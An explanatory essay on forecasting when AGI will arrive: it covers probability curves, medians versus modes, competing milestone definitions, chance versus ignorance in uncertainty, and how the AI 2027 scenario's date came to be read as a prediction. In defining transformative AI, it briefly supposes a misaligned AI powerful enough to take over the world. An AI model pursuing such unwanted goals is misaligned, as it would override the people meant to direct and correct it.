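# Forecasting when AGI will arrive under deep uncertainty, and how that uncertainty compares with other events

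## What a forecast of AGI's arrival date says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Researchers, AI companies, professional forecasters and governments have tried for years to estimate when it will arrive, and their answers differ widely. Some company heads said in September 2026 that it is already here. Others give dates around 2040 or later, and many forecasters give a range of decades around their best guess. The estimates are still far apart, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that most have moved earlier over the past five years.

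People also plan for earthquakes, pandemics and new technologies without knowing when they will arrive. Whether AGI resembles those cases depends on what is uncertain about it. To understand a forecast of AGI's arrival, a reader needs to know how the forecaster spreads probability over the years, which event they count as its arrival, and what they assume about the world in the meantime.

### A date as a curve

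A careful forecaster divides 100 percentage points of probability among all the years in which AGI could arrive and the possibility that it never does, rather than picking one year. The curve below shows such a forecast as of the end of 2026, using numbers invented for illustration.

```
Period       Chance of arrival                  Total so far
2027–2031    ████████████████████        20%        20%
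2032–2036    █████████████████████████   25%        45%
2037–2041    ███████████████             15%        60%
2042–2046    ██████████                  10%        70%
2047–2051    ███████                      7%        77%
2052–2056    █████                        5%        82%
2057–2061    ████                         4%        86%
2062–2066    ████                         4%        90%
after 2066   █████                        5%        95%
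never        █████                        5%
```

The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. If each band's probability is spread evenly over its five years, the running total passes 50% during 2038. The *mode* is the most likely year, and it falls earlier, in the 2032–2036 peak. The total is only 45% at the end of 2036, so this forecaster gives a 55% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then.

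The *80% interval* runs from the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of having arrived to the date by which it has a 90% chance. In this forecast, that is from the middle of 2029 to the end of 2066. The interval begins about nine years before the median and ends about 28 years after it. This lopsidedness is called *right skew*, and it occurs because an event that has not yet happened cannot happen before today but has no latest possible date.

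Even a minority share for "never" can delay a forecast's median by years and remove its later dates. If F(t) is the chance of arrival by date t and n is the share for "never", F(t) can approach 1 − n but not exceed it. Suppose a second forecaster draws the same shape but sets n at 30% instead of 5%. The median moves from 2038 to 2045, and there is no 90% date, because F(t) cannot exceed 70%. With n above 50%, there is no median date either. Sarma and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether current approaches can reach AGI as well as about when, so a quoted median of 2038 may account for the chance that AGI never arrives, or it may assume that AGI eventually does.

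The same curve also gives the *hazard rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. At the end of 2026, the invented forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2037–2041 and a 55% chance of not arriving before 2037. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2037, the chance for 2037–2041 rises to 15/55, or 27%. The median also moves to 2048, ten years later than before, even if the forecaster has learned nothing else in that time.

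Published curves look like this. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses one by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Its mode is 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own curve has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. Both curves date from earlier in 2026. In late November, Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

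### Which event the date refers to

AGI has no settled definition. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays that Google DeepMind opened in September 2026, uses it for systems with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). That same month, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

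Ord compares the problem to hikers looking up at a cloud on a mountain. From the valley they can see that their path goes through the cloud, but as the mist thickens around them, they cannot agree on the step at which they entered it. The concept of the cloud was most useful when they were planning the route. On this view, a vague threshold can still support a forecast made from a distance. Some of the spread in dates will come from the vagueness itself, though, and that part matters more as the threshold gets close.

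Many forecasters use narrower milestones instead. Katja Grace and colleagues ask about two of them in their large surveys of AI researchers. *High-level machine intelligence* is the point at which machines, working without human help, could do any task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. *Full automation of labour* concerns every occupation instead of every task. The two sound nearly identical, yet the researchers' median date for occupations was 69 years later than their median for tasks. Sarma and colleagues take full automation to require economic deployment as well as capability, which would account for some of the gap. The careers charity 80,000 Hours objects in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that occupations are just bundles of tasks, and it also considers the possibility that respondents did not think the questions through.

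The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by the choices an AI company would make. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the *Automated Coder* as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the *Superhuman AI Researcher* roughly where a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Neither milestone requires a machine that can practise law or fix a boiler, so both could come well before high-level machine intelligence.

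*Transformative AI* is a milestone based on AI's effects. Ord loosely defines it as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and would be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (pursued goals that people did not want). Ord chose this threshold to help with planning, since projects that produce results only after that point will likely do so in a very different world. Other writers use the same term for different thresholds.

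These milestones have no clear order of difficulty. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus has a question on AGI with four conditions, including general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours considers that definition too strict, because robotics lags behind other abilities, but also too loose, because it leaves out long-running independent work and new scientific insight. A system could meet the Metaculus conditions and still fail at most remote office jobs, or do those jobs well and fail the robotics condition.

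Forecasts also carry conditions, which people often leave out when they repeat the date. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies do impose such a slowdown, 2027 could pass without the milestone and the forecast would not be wrong, because its condition was not met. An unconditional forecast has to account for the chance of a slowdown, as well as the chance of a war or a collapse in investment.

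### Deep uncertainty

The chance of throwing a seven with two fair dice is a known risk. The dice can land in 36 equally likely ways, and six of those add up to seven, so the chance is one in six. Nobody knows what the next throw will be, but everyone who understands dice agrees on the possible results and their probabilities, and anyone who doubts the figure can test it by throwing the dice a thousand times.

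*Deep uncertainty* means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, its probabilities or the value of the outcomes. AGI's arrival is uncertain in all three ways. The right model is unclear, for example. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) previously extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they write that it is unclear what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, which requires its own assumptions.

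Forecasters also disagree about the probabilities. In their November conversation with Patel, Kokotajlo and the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil discussed a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving AI research on a roughly fixed stock of computing hardware. Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo's figure was above 50%. Both know the field well and were discussing the same idea, but there are no earlier AGI arrivals against which to check their estimates. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

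People who accept the same forecast may still act differently because they value the outcomes differently. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

Forecasters still have some evidence about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and investment are informative about what comes next. A forecaster can assign probabilities to possible arrival dates even under deep uncertainty, though some analysts object to putting probabilities on such an event at all. These probabilities reflect the forecaster's judgement, and someone else can reach very different ones without making an arithmetic mistake or overlooking a fact.

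### Four forecasters side by side

Legg's forecast below comes from an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. It predates the other three forecasters' statements, which are from October and November 2026. Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind with Legg, spoke to The Wall Street Journal for a profile that Kanchwala (2026) summarised in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Patel explained a change of mind in the essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Erdil's figures come from Patel's written summary of Erdil's conversation with Kokotajlo.

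| Forecaster | Milestone | What the forecaster gave | Type of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI": an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 | Chance by a year (at 50%, also the median) |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so about 2028 or 2029 | Span with no probability |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | A couple of years, possibly a couple of months | Expected date with no probability |
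| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | Expected latest date with no probability |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | Median |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Chance by a year |

Legg and Hassabis give similar dates for AGI but mean different milestones. Legg distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI, which includes exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories, and in the same interview expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Hassabis's standard is close to Legg's full AGI, since Hassabis has proposed testing for AGI by training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Counting three to six years from the start of 2028 puts Legg's full AGI at roughly 2031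 to 2034, later than Hassabis's date. This estimate is crude, and Legg may have shortened the gap since that interview, but it allows a fairer comparison than the dates in the table.

It is also unclear whether Hassabis's "two to three years" is a rough median, the peak of his probability curve, or a range that he thinks very likely contains the date. The same is true of both of Patel's rows. Readers can tell that both forecasters expect AGI soon, but not how surprised either would be if it hadn't arrived by 2031.

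Patel's statement about experts in every field and Erdil's about an intelligence explosion are the closest match, since both describe AI at or above the level of the best human experts. They do not contradict each other, because Erdil gives about an 80% chance of no such explosion before 2029 and Patel's deadline is later. Determining how far apart they are would require Erdil's probability for 2030 or a probability from Patel.

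Erdil's two numbers do not belong on one curve either, because full automation requires more than an AI that outperforms experts. The summary does not define "full automation", which makes it hard to compare even Erdil's own forecasts over time. Ord quotes an earlier Erdil median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The move from 2045 to 2040 may be a change of mind, and if the newer milestone also includes physical work, the change is larger than five years. Ord also quotes Patel's earlier median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. Patel's new date is two years earlier and is for a harder milestone, so that forecast has also shifted by more than the dates suggest.

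## Chance and ignorance as sources of uncertainty about a date

Uncertainty about when something will happen is *aleatory* (from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice) when it comes from chance in the process itself. A gambler waiting for a particular number on a roulette wheel faces this kind of uncertainty, which remains even when people understand the process completely. Uncertainty is *epistemic* (from the Greek for knowledge) when it comes from lack of knowledge, and evidence could in principle reduce it. For example, someone waiting for a parcel without a tracking number is missing facts that other people have, such as whether it has left the warehouse.

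AGI forecasts contain both. The mix matters because research can narrow a forecast only where there are missing facts to find.

### Two meanings of probability

The word "probability" is used for both chance and ignorance. It can mean how often something happens or how strongly the evidence supports a belief. The philosopher Ian Hacking asked why one word has both meanings in *The Emergence of Probability* (2nd ed., 2006). According to the historian Lorraine Daston's summary in *The History of Emergences* (2007), his answer was that around 1660 an old idea of probability as the opinion of respected authorities merged with a newer idea that things in nature are signs of other things. People have mixed up the two meanings ever since. Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell objected that ancient writers on rhetoric and divination already had the concept of evidence that Hacking thought was new. The word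 is ambiguous whether or not they are right about when the concept arose.

Daston illustrates the ambiguity with a forecast of a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The forecast could mean that the meteorologists are 70% certain of rain, that it rained on 70% of similar days in the past, that it will rain for 70% of the day, or that 70% of meteorologists expect rain. The official meaning is closest to the one about similar days.

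A 50% chance of AGI by 2040 cannot have that meaning, because there are no similar cases to count. It could be one forecaster's degree of belief or the share of experts who expect AGI by then, and these can come apart. If half of a group are sure that AGI will arrive by 2040 and half are sure that it won't, the group's average is 50% although none of its members would give that figure. (Surveys can measure how much of the spread lies within each expert's forecast and how much lies between experts.)

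### Two events with the same mean wait

Two invented events show how chance and ignorance affect a forecast. Event A has a known, constant hazard rate of 1/27.5, or about 0.036, a year, so all of the uncertainty about its date comes from chance. The mean wait under a constant hazard is one divided by the rate, which is 27.5 years for A.

Event B also has a constant hazard, but the forecaster does not know which of two rates is true. They give even odds to a fast rate of 0.2 a year, with a mean wait of 5 years, and a slow rate of 0.02 a year, with a mean wait of 50 years. The expected wait is again 27.5 years, the average of the two.

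| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 27.5 years | 27.5 years |
| 10% chance of arrival by | year 3 | year 1 |
| 50% chance of arrival by | year 19 | year 9 |
| 90% chance of arrival by | year 63 | year 80 |
| Chance of arrival within ten years | 30% | 52% |
| Mean further wait, if nothing happens for ten years | 27.5 years | 44 years |
| Median further wait, if nothing happens for ten years | 19 years | 27 years |

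If event A has not happened after ten years, its forecast stays the same, because the forecaster already knew the rate and A is as likely in the next year as it was in the first. For event B, the same wait is evidence about the rate. The chance of waiting that long is e^(−0.2 × 10), or 13.5%, at the fast rate and e^(−0.02 × 10), or 81.9%, at the slow rate. Since the two rates started out equally likely, the probability of the fast rate falls from 50% to 13.5 / (13.5 + 81.9), or about 14%. The mean further wait for B is then 0.14 × 5 + 0.86 × 50, or about 44 years.

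B's hazard rate, averaged over the forecaster's beliefs, also falls during those ten years, from 0.11 to about 0.046 a year. It falls because the forecaster has become more confident that the slower of the two possible rates is correct, while the rates themselves have not changed.

AGI forecasts partly resemble event B. If current methods may be enough to reach AGI but may also lack something important, each year without AGI is some evidence that they lack it. But forecasters also see AI's progress, which can be evidence in the other direction. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord reproduces a graph in which the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period. The absence of AGI in those years was, on its own, a reason to move the forecast later, but what forecasters learned about AI's progress evidently outweighed it.

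The *law of total variance* measures how much of a forecast's spread comes from each source. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If T is the wait and M is the model that turns out to be correct, then:

```
Var(T)  =  E[Var(T|M)]  +  Var(E[T|M])
total      within models   between models
```

The within-model term is the average variance that would remain if the forecaster learned which model is correct. The between-model term is the variance of the models' mean dates. For event B, M is the rate. The variance of a wait with a constant hazard is the square of its mean, so it is 25 for the fast rate and 2,500 for the slow one, and the within-model term is their average, 1,262.5. The two means, 5 and 50, are each 22.5 years from the overall mean, so the between-model term is 22.5², or 506.25. The total variance is 1,768.75, of which about 71% is within models (chance) and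 29% is between them (ignorance).

So a perfect study of B's rate would remove 29% of the variance on average. If it found the fast rate, the variance would drop from about 1,769 to 25. If it found the slow rate, the variance would rise to 2,500, and the 80% interval would widen from years 1–80 to years 5–115. Successful research on AGI could likewise widen forecasters' range of dates.

### Whether the split depends on the model

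Engineers who assess the safety of structures have argued for decades about how to distinguish chance from ignorance. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if they do not. On this definition, two competent modellers can label the same uncertainty differently.

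The US National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviewed guidelines that told earthquake analysts to keep uncertainty from chance strictly apart from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. It compared two models of the same site. One treats earthquakes as striking at random across a region, and the other treats them as coming from particular faults whose number, positions and stresses are unknown. Because little is known about the faults, both models give about the same average hazard and total uncertainty. But far more of the uncertainty in the fault model is epistemic, because it treats as unknown facts what the random model treats as chance.

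*Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* reports a similar result from a simulation of leaks. The analysts first treated when a defect starts as the epistemic variable, and then how fast it grows. The mean estimate of the chance of a leak was the same both times, but the upper and lower bounds differed greatly.

The same relabelling works for events A and B. Suppose a hidden timer fixed the date of event A long ago, and the forecaster knows only how likely each setting is. If those likelihoods follow A's curve, every number in A's column of the table stays the same, including the forecast after ten years. But all of the uncertainty is now ignorance, because anyone who could read the timer would know the date. Conversely, suppose event B comes from a well-understood process whose hazard really does decline from 0.11 a year towards 0.02. B's column also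 stays the same, but all of its uncertainty is now chance.

The split between chance and ignorance therefore depends on the model. Neither a probability curve nor the way a forecast changes after ten years without the event reveals it. The split is still not arbitrary, because whether there is something to learn that would narrow the date, such as a timer to read, is a fact about the world, and a forecaster who calls an uncertainty reducible can be wrong.

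The choice of model also affects how forecasters report their confidence. B's forecaster can say that the chance of arrival within ten years is 52%, and can add that it ranges from 18% under the slow rate to 86% under the fast rate. A forecaster who used the declining hazard would give 52% with no range. The earthquake panel warned that decisions based on such ranges, or on the median of the possible probabilities, depend on an essentially arbitrary choice of model, while decisions based on the average do not.

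The panel uses a coin flip as an example of when it does not matter whether uncertainty is labeled chance or ignorance. The uncertainty is all chance before the flip and all ignorance once the coin has landed but is still covered, yet a rational person would accept the same bets at both times. In the panel's view, decisions should depend on how much of the uncertainty later information might explain, because that determines how far the estimate could move during a project.

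Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also argue for keeping the distinction because shared ignorance links events that otherwise look independent. Suppose two companies are trying to build AGI, each with the same odds as event B. If their rates are unrelated, the chance that both fail for ten years is 0.477², or 23%. If one unknown fact about AI sets the rate for both, the chance is 34%, because in the slow case both are slow. A forecaster who treated the companies as independent would be too confident that at least one will succeed if they all rely on the same untested assumption.

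### What more data can remove

Machine-learning researchers use the same two terms to distinguish AI predictions that are uncertain because the data are noisy from those that are uncertain because the model was trained on too little data. Since 2025, several researchers have argued that two categories are not enough.

Researchers do not agree on how to measure ignorance. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 post by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci on the ICLR Blogposts site, considers a learner who has ruled out every possibility except two opposite ones. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. Event B's forecaster is in a similar position, with just two possible rates left that differ by a factor of ten. The post also reports tests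 of twelve methods for estimating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. In every method, the two estimates had a rank correlation between 0.8 and 0.999, so they were largely measuring the same thing.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that the right measure of uncertainty depends on how bad different errors would be for the decision the forecast informs. Variance is the right measure when the harm from an error grows with the square of its size in years. If a planner cares about ratios instead, so that forecasting 10 years for a 5-year wait is as bad as forecasting 100 for a 50-year wait, the variance of the logarithm of the wait makes more sense. On that scale, event B's uncertainty is 55% chance and 45% ignorance, instead of 71% and 29%. Anyone who claims that some percentage of the uncertainty about AGI is reducible therefore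 needs to specify a measure as well as a model.

Another problem is that "epistemic" does not mean "reducible with more data." *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. A hidden switch is on or off with equal odds. All the available data come from one place, where the results are fair coin flips regardless of the switch. The forecaster has to predict a result in another place, where the result matches the switch. More coin flips will not help, but one observation from the second place would remove the uncertainty.

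Young concludes that there are two kinds of epistemic uncertainty: *sample-reducible*, which shrinks with more of the same data, and *mechanism-reducible*, which shrinks only with data from a different source. In practice, a few useful observations may be mixed in with the rest. If one in a thousand is useful, a sample of a hundred has about a 90% chance of containing none.

A better model can also remove what looks like chance. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, trained neural networks on an artificial problem for which they knew the true probabilities. The smallest networks were less certain than they should have been, even with 20,000 training examples. The usual definitions would count this extra uncertainty as noise in the data, because more data did not remove it, yet larger networks did. In another test, networks trained on few examples were overconfident,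 and more data made them less certain while bringing them closer to the truth.

Some researchers still defend the two-way split between chance and ignorance. Alamri and colleagues report that Sale and colleagues (2026) blame its apparent failures on particular mathematical versions of it. On that view, whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on what a given setup allows to change, such as the amount of data or the choice of model. Alamri and colleagues mostly agree, but want people to specify each time what can change. For AGI, the useful question is which observations could reduce an uncertainty, and whether anyone can make them before AGI arrives.

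### Sorting the uncertainty about AGI

Nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs, or whether current methods can reach it. This uncertainty is mostly ignorance, since the answers presumably do not depend on luck, but much of it may be mechanism-reducible. For example, measuring AI on more coding tasks would show more precisely how fast the length of tasks it can complete is growing, but not what length is enough to replace a company's software engineers. Learning that would require watching AI run large software projects without human engineers, and by the time that is possible, the milestone may be very close. Research can reduce this uncertainty before AGI arrives, but perhaps not until shortly beforehand.

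The forecaster's list of models may also be incomplete. The law of total variance counts disagreement only among the models on the list, so it misses ignorance about models nobody has thought of. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats such ignorance as a third category, alongside chance and ordinary ignorance, and connects it with deep uncertainty. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years ago. A forecaster at that time could have studied every approach in use and still had an incomplete list.

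Past rates of AI progress are the easiest to study, because more of the same data helps. Future rates are harder, since they depend on investment and on how much AI speeds up its own development. Kokotajlo and Erdil gave very different chances of a software-only singularity within three years, and by the end of 2029 they will probably know who was closer. If the singularity does happen, though, they may find out only as AGI arrives.

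There is a little evidence that such disagreements can shrink. Ord notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs has moved later, while Erdil's has moved earlier. But these are only two people, and they could have influenced each other. Ord thinks the overall uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us. That seems right for the exact date, but forecasters could still rule out some of the earliest or latest dates well before then.

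A war over Taiwan could cut off much of the West's supply of advanced chips, and a crash in AI investment could bankrupt leading companies. Ord mentions both as possible by 2035. They are chance events to an AI forecaster, though a government planning an invasion would know more. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that is irreducible in practice, given the model in use, from uncertainty that nobody can remove, according to a fundamental theory. Uncertainty about wars and crashes is irreducible only in practice, but that makes little difference to someone who has no means of predicting them.

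Research can still improve estimates of how often chance events such as wars and investment crashes happen. *Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty in Reliability Analysis*, by Li and colleagues, uses wind as an example. The wind on a building varies by chance, but engineers learn its pattern from past records, and longer records improve their estimates. Records of wars and investment crashes are much shorter and less regular than wind records, so research can improve estimates of their frequency less.

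Human choices make the date of AGI uncertain because governments or companies could pause AI development. For an outside forecaster, this uncertainty is partly ignorance about what leaders intend and partly chance in how politics turns out, though for the leaders a pause is a decision. The forecast can also affect the date it predicts, since a credible warning that AGI is a year away might persuade a government to impose a pause. Political research may reduce the uncertainty somewhat. A forecaster can also assume that there will be no pause, but this leaves the uncertainty out of the forecast without reducing it.

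A possible pause adds relatively more uncertainty to a narrow forecast than to a wide one. Suppose there is an independent 30% chance of a five-year delay. The mean date moves 1.5 years later, and the variance rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 5², or 5.25. That is negligible next to event B's variance of 1,769. But for a forecaster who expects AGI in about three years, give or take a year, the same pause would account for most of the variance.

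The vagueness of the milestone is a source of uncertainty separate from chance and from ignorance about AI. Like Ord's hikers in the cloud, people with a complete record of AI's development could still disagree about the year AGI arrived. To some extent, they already disagree about whether it has arrived. Ord cites a *Nature* piece from February 2026 arguing that the best AI systems of the time were AGI. He calls the question debatable, though he sets the bar a bit higher himself.

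A sharper definition of AGI will remove the uncertainty that comes from vagueness in the term, but more research on AI will not. This vagueness hardly matters while other uncertainties are large. Suppose it spreads the possible arrival date evenly over six years, which adds 3 to the variance. If the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from all other sources is 30 years, vagueness makes up about 0.3% of the total variance. If research and the passage of time reduce that standard deviation to two years, vagueness makes up 43%. Forecasters who expect AGI within a few years therefore have the most to gain from saying exactly what they mean by it.

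## Why a single date misleads when the spread is wide

Even forecasters who define AGI precisely leave out most of what they believe when they name one year. Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve for AI that matches top experts, for example, has a median of 2030 but an 80% interval that runs from 2027 to after 2050. Toby Ord's Forethought essay divides the same curve by US presidential term:

| Period | Chance of arrival | Chance if AGI has not arrived earlier |
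|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 35% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | – |

The last column divides by the probability still left, which is 72% at the start of the second term.

The next term is the most likely one, but Kokotajlo gives a 65% chance that AGI arrives in some other period. Ord thinks it would be a mistake to plan as if the most likely term were certain. Someone who did would be unprepared for AGI before 2029 and would miss the opportunities that a later arrival offers. The median of 2030 also doesn't show how long the wait could be. If AGI has not arrived by January 2033, there is a 65% chance (24/37) that it will take at least four more years.

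### Mode, median and mean on one curve

All four of these headlines are accurate summaries of Kokotajlo's curve:

| Summary | Value | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2028 | "2028 is the most likely year for AGI" |
| Chance by the end of 2028 | 27% | "AGI unlikely before 2029" |
| Median | 2030 | "Even odds of AGI by 2030" |
| Mean, if AGI is certain to arrive eventually | Roughly 2035–2049 | "AGI expected around 2040" |

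The first two headlines can both be true, because 2028 can be the most likely single year for AGI to arrive even if it will probably arrive later.

The mean is a range here because it depends on how late the dates after 2050 fall, and those dates have at least a tenth of the probability. Placing the rest of the probability at the midpoint of each period gives a mean of about 2035 if the last tenth averages 2060, 2039 if it averages 2100, and 2049 if it averages 2200. The mean is therefore most sensitive to the late dates, which the forecaster knows least about.

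Ord suspects that much of the disagreement about AGI comes from people describing different parts of similar curves. AI's promoters and people worried about extinction both stress that AI could transform the world within a few years. More conservative commentators reply that ten to twenty years is more likely, and both claims are true on Ord's own curve.

Ord also worries about how people interpret a median forecast. Kokotajlo's median was four years away at the time, and Ord thinks almost everyone would take "four years" to mean three to five. Kokotajlo gave 35% to the whole term that contains those years, so he gave the years themselves at most 35%. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists fourteen mistakes that Ord often sees, including this habit of keeping the central estimate and dropping the error bars.

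Ord imagines a policymaker who studies Kokotajlo's curve and concludes that he has "no idea when it will happen", because AGI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside even that range. Ord calls this a pretty good summary, though he admits that it undersells the curve. It does so by quite a lot, since Kokotajlo gave a 63% chance of arrival before January 2033, which is useful for a government to know.

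### Why the mean can be infinite

When people say that they have a two-year AGI timeline, they rarely say which statistic they mean. Koby Lewis (2026), in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, first assumed that it was the mean, but a forecaster who thinks AGI might never arrive has no finite mean. If T is the wait and n is the probability of "never", then:

```
E[T]  =  (1 − n) × E[T | AGI arrives]  +  n × ∞
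```

If the arrival time T is treated as infinite when AGI never arrives, the mean of T is infinite even if n, the probability of that outcome, is one in a million. If T is instead given no value in those cases, the mean is undefined. Lewis mentions a permanent ban on AGI and an unrelated catastrophe as reasons to give "never" some probability.

The mean wait for AGI can be infinite even when AGI is certain to arrive. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard rate is constant and considers every value between 0 and 0.2 a year equally likely. Their median wait is 8 years and they give a 90% chance of arrival within 50 years, but their mean wait is infinite because rates close to zero produce such long waits.

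One solution is the *conditional mean*, which averages only the cases where AGI arrives. It is finite for most curves, but it ignores the chance that AGI never arrives. The two invented forecasters who gave "never" 5% and 30% have medians seven years apart but identical conditional means.

Lewis thinks most people mean the median, which avoids these problems as long as the probability of "never" is below 50%. He suggests that forecasters say which statistic they are using and mention any substantial chance of "never". One commenter on the post usually thinks in modes instead, which makes timelines sound shorter.

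### The average date and the average outcome

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2 years or in 18, so the mean wait is 10 years. A government starts a ten-year programme to protect its power grid from AI-assisted attacks and completes a tenth of the work each year. If AGI arrived at the mean date, the programme would be complete. But under this forecast, the programme will be either 20% or 100% complete when AGI arrives, for an average of 60%.

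A research field that doubles in size every five years would be 4 times its present size at the mean date. But it would be 1.3 times as large after 2 years and 12.1 times as large after 18, for an average of 6.7. A planner who considers only the mean date will overrate the grid programme and underrate the research field.

These are examples of *Jensen's inequality*. Let f(T) be the outcome of a plan if AGI arrives after T years. If each extra year adds no more than the one before, as with the power grid, the average outcome E[f(T)] is at most f(E[T]), the outcome at the average date. If each extra year adds no less than the one before, as with the research field, E[f(T)] is at least f(E[T]). The two are sure to be equal only if every year adds the same amount or the date is certain.

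Many plans have a deadline because they must take effect before transformative AI arrives. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and gives about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before then. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have if it were sure to be in time. Jensen's inequality does not apply to a sudden deadline, but a single date still gives the wrong answer, because Ord's median of 2038 would make the book look certain to be in time.

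On Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, a project that pays off in January 2033 has a 37% chance of doing so before AGI arrives. Someone who planned around only the median date, which is earlier, would treat the project as worthless. But if its success would be worth more than 2.7 times as much as that of a project certain to pay off in time, it is the better choice on average.

### How a scenario became a prediction

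*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds the best humans. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was 2031.

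The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year. Rewriting was also a lot of work, Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. At the launch, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In it, Scott Alexander, another co-author, suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly an 80% chance that events would go more slowly. On a right-skewed curve, a story set in the most likely year can still be faster than its authors expect.

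A story that follows the most likely step at each point also tends to leave out surprises. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance each month. A month-by-month story would never include it, because it probably won't happen in any given month. Yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is 67%. Such a story tends to leave out delays for the same reason. Lifland says the team tried to correct for this, though probably not enough.

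Adding up the median or most likely durations of the stages in a scenario also gives too early a date. Suppose AGI requires two stages in a row, each with a constant hazard rate of 0.1 a year. The median for each stage is 6.9 years, but the median for both together is 16.8 years, not 13.9. Each stage is most likely to end right after it begins, so the modes add up to zero, but the second stage is most likely to end in year 10. Only the means, 10 years each, add up correctly, to 20 years. The medians don't add up in Lifland's own forecast either. He told AXRP that his median for AI that matches top experts was three years after his median for an Automated Coder, although his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

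The scenario reached a large audience. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland thinks the name helped draw more attention to the date than the team had anticipated, and that some people were annoyed if 2027 was not the authors' median. On 22 November 2025, the authors added a note to the top of the page saying that they do not know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their most likely year at publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

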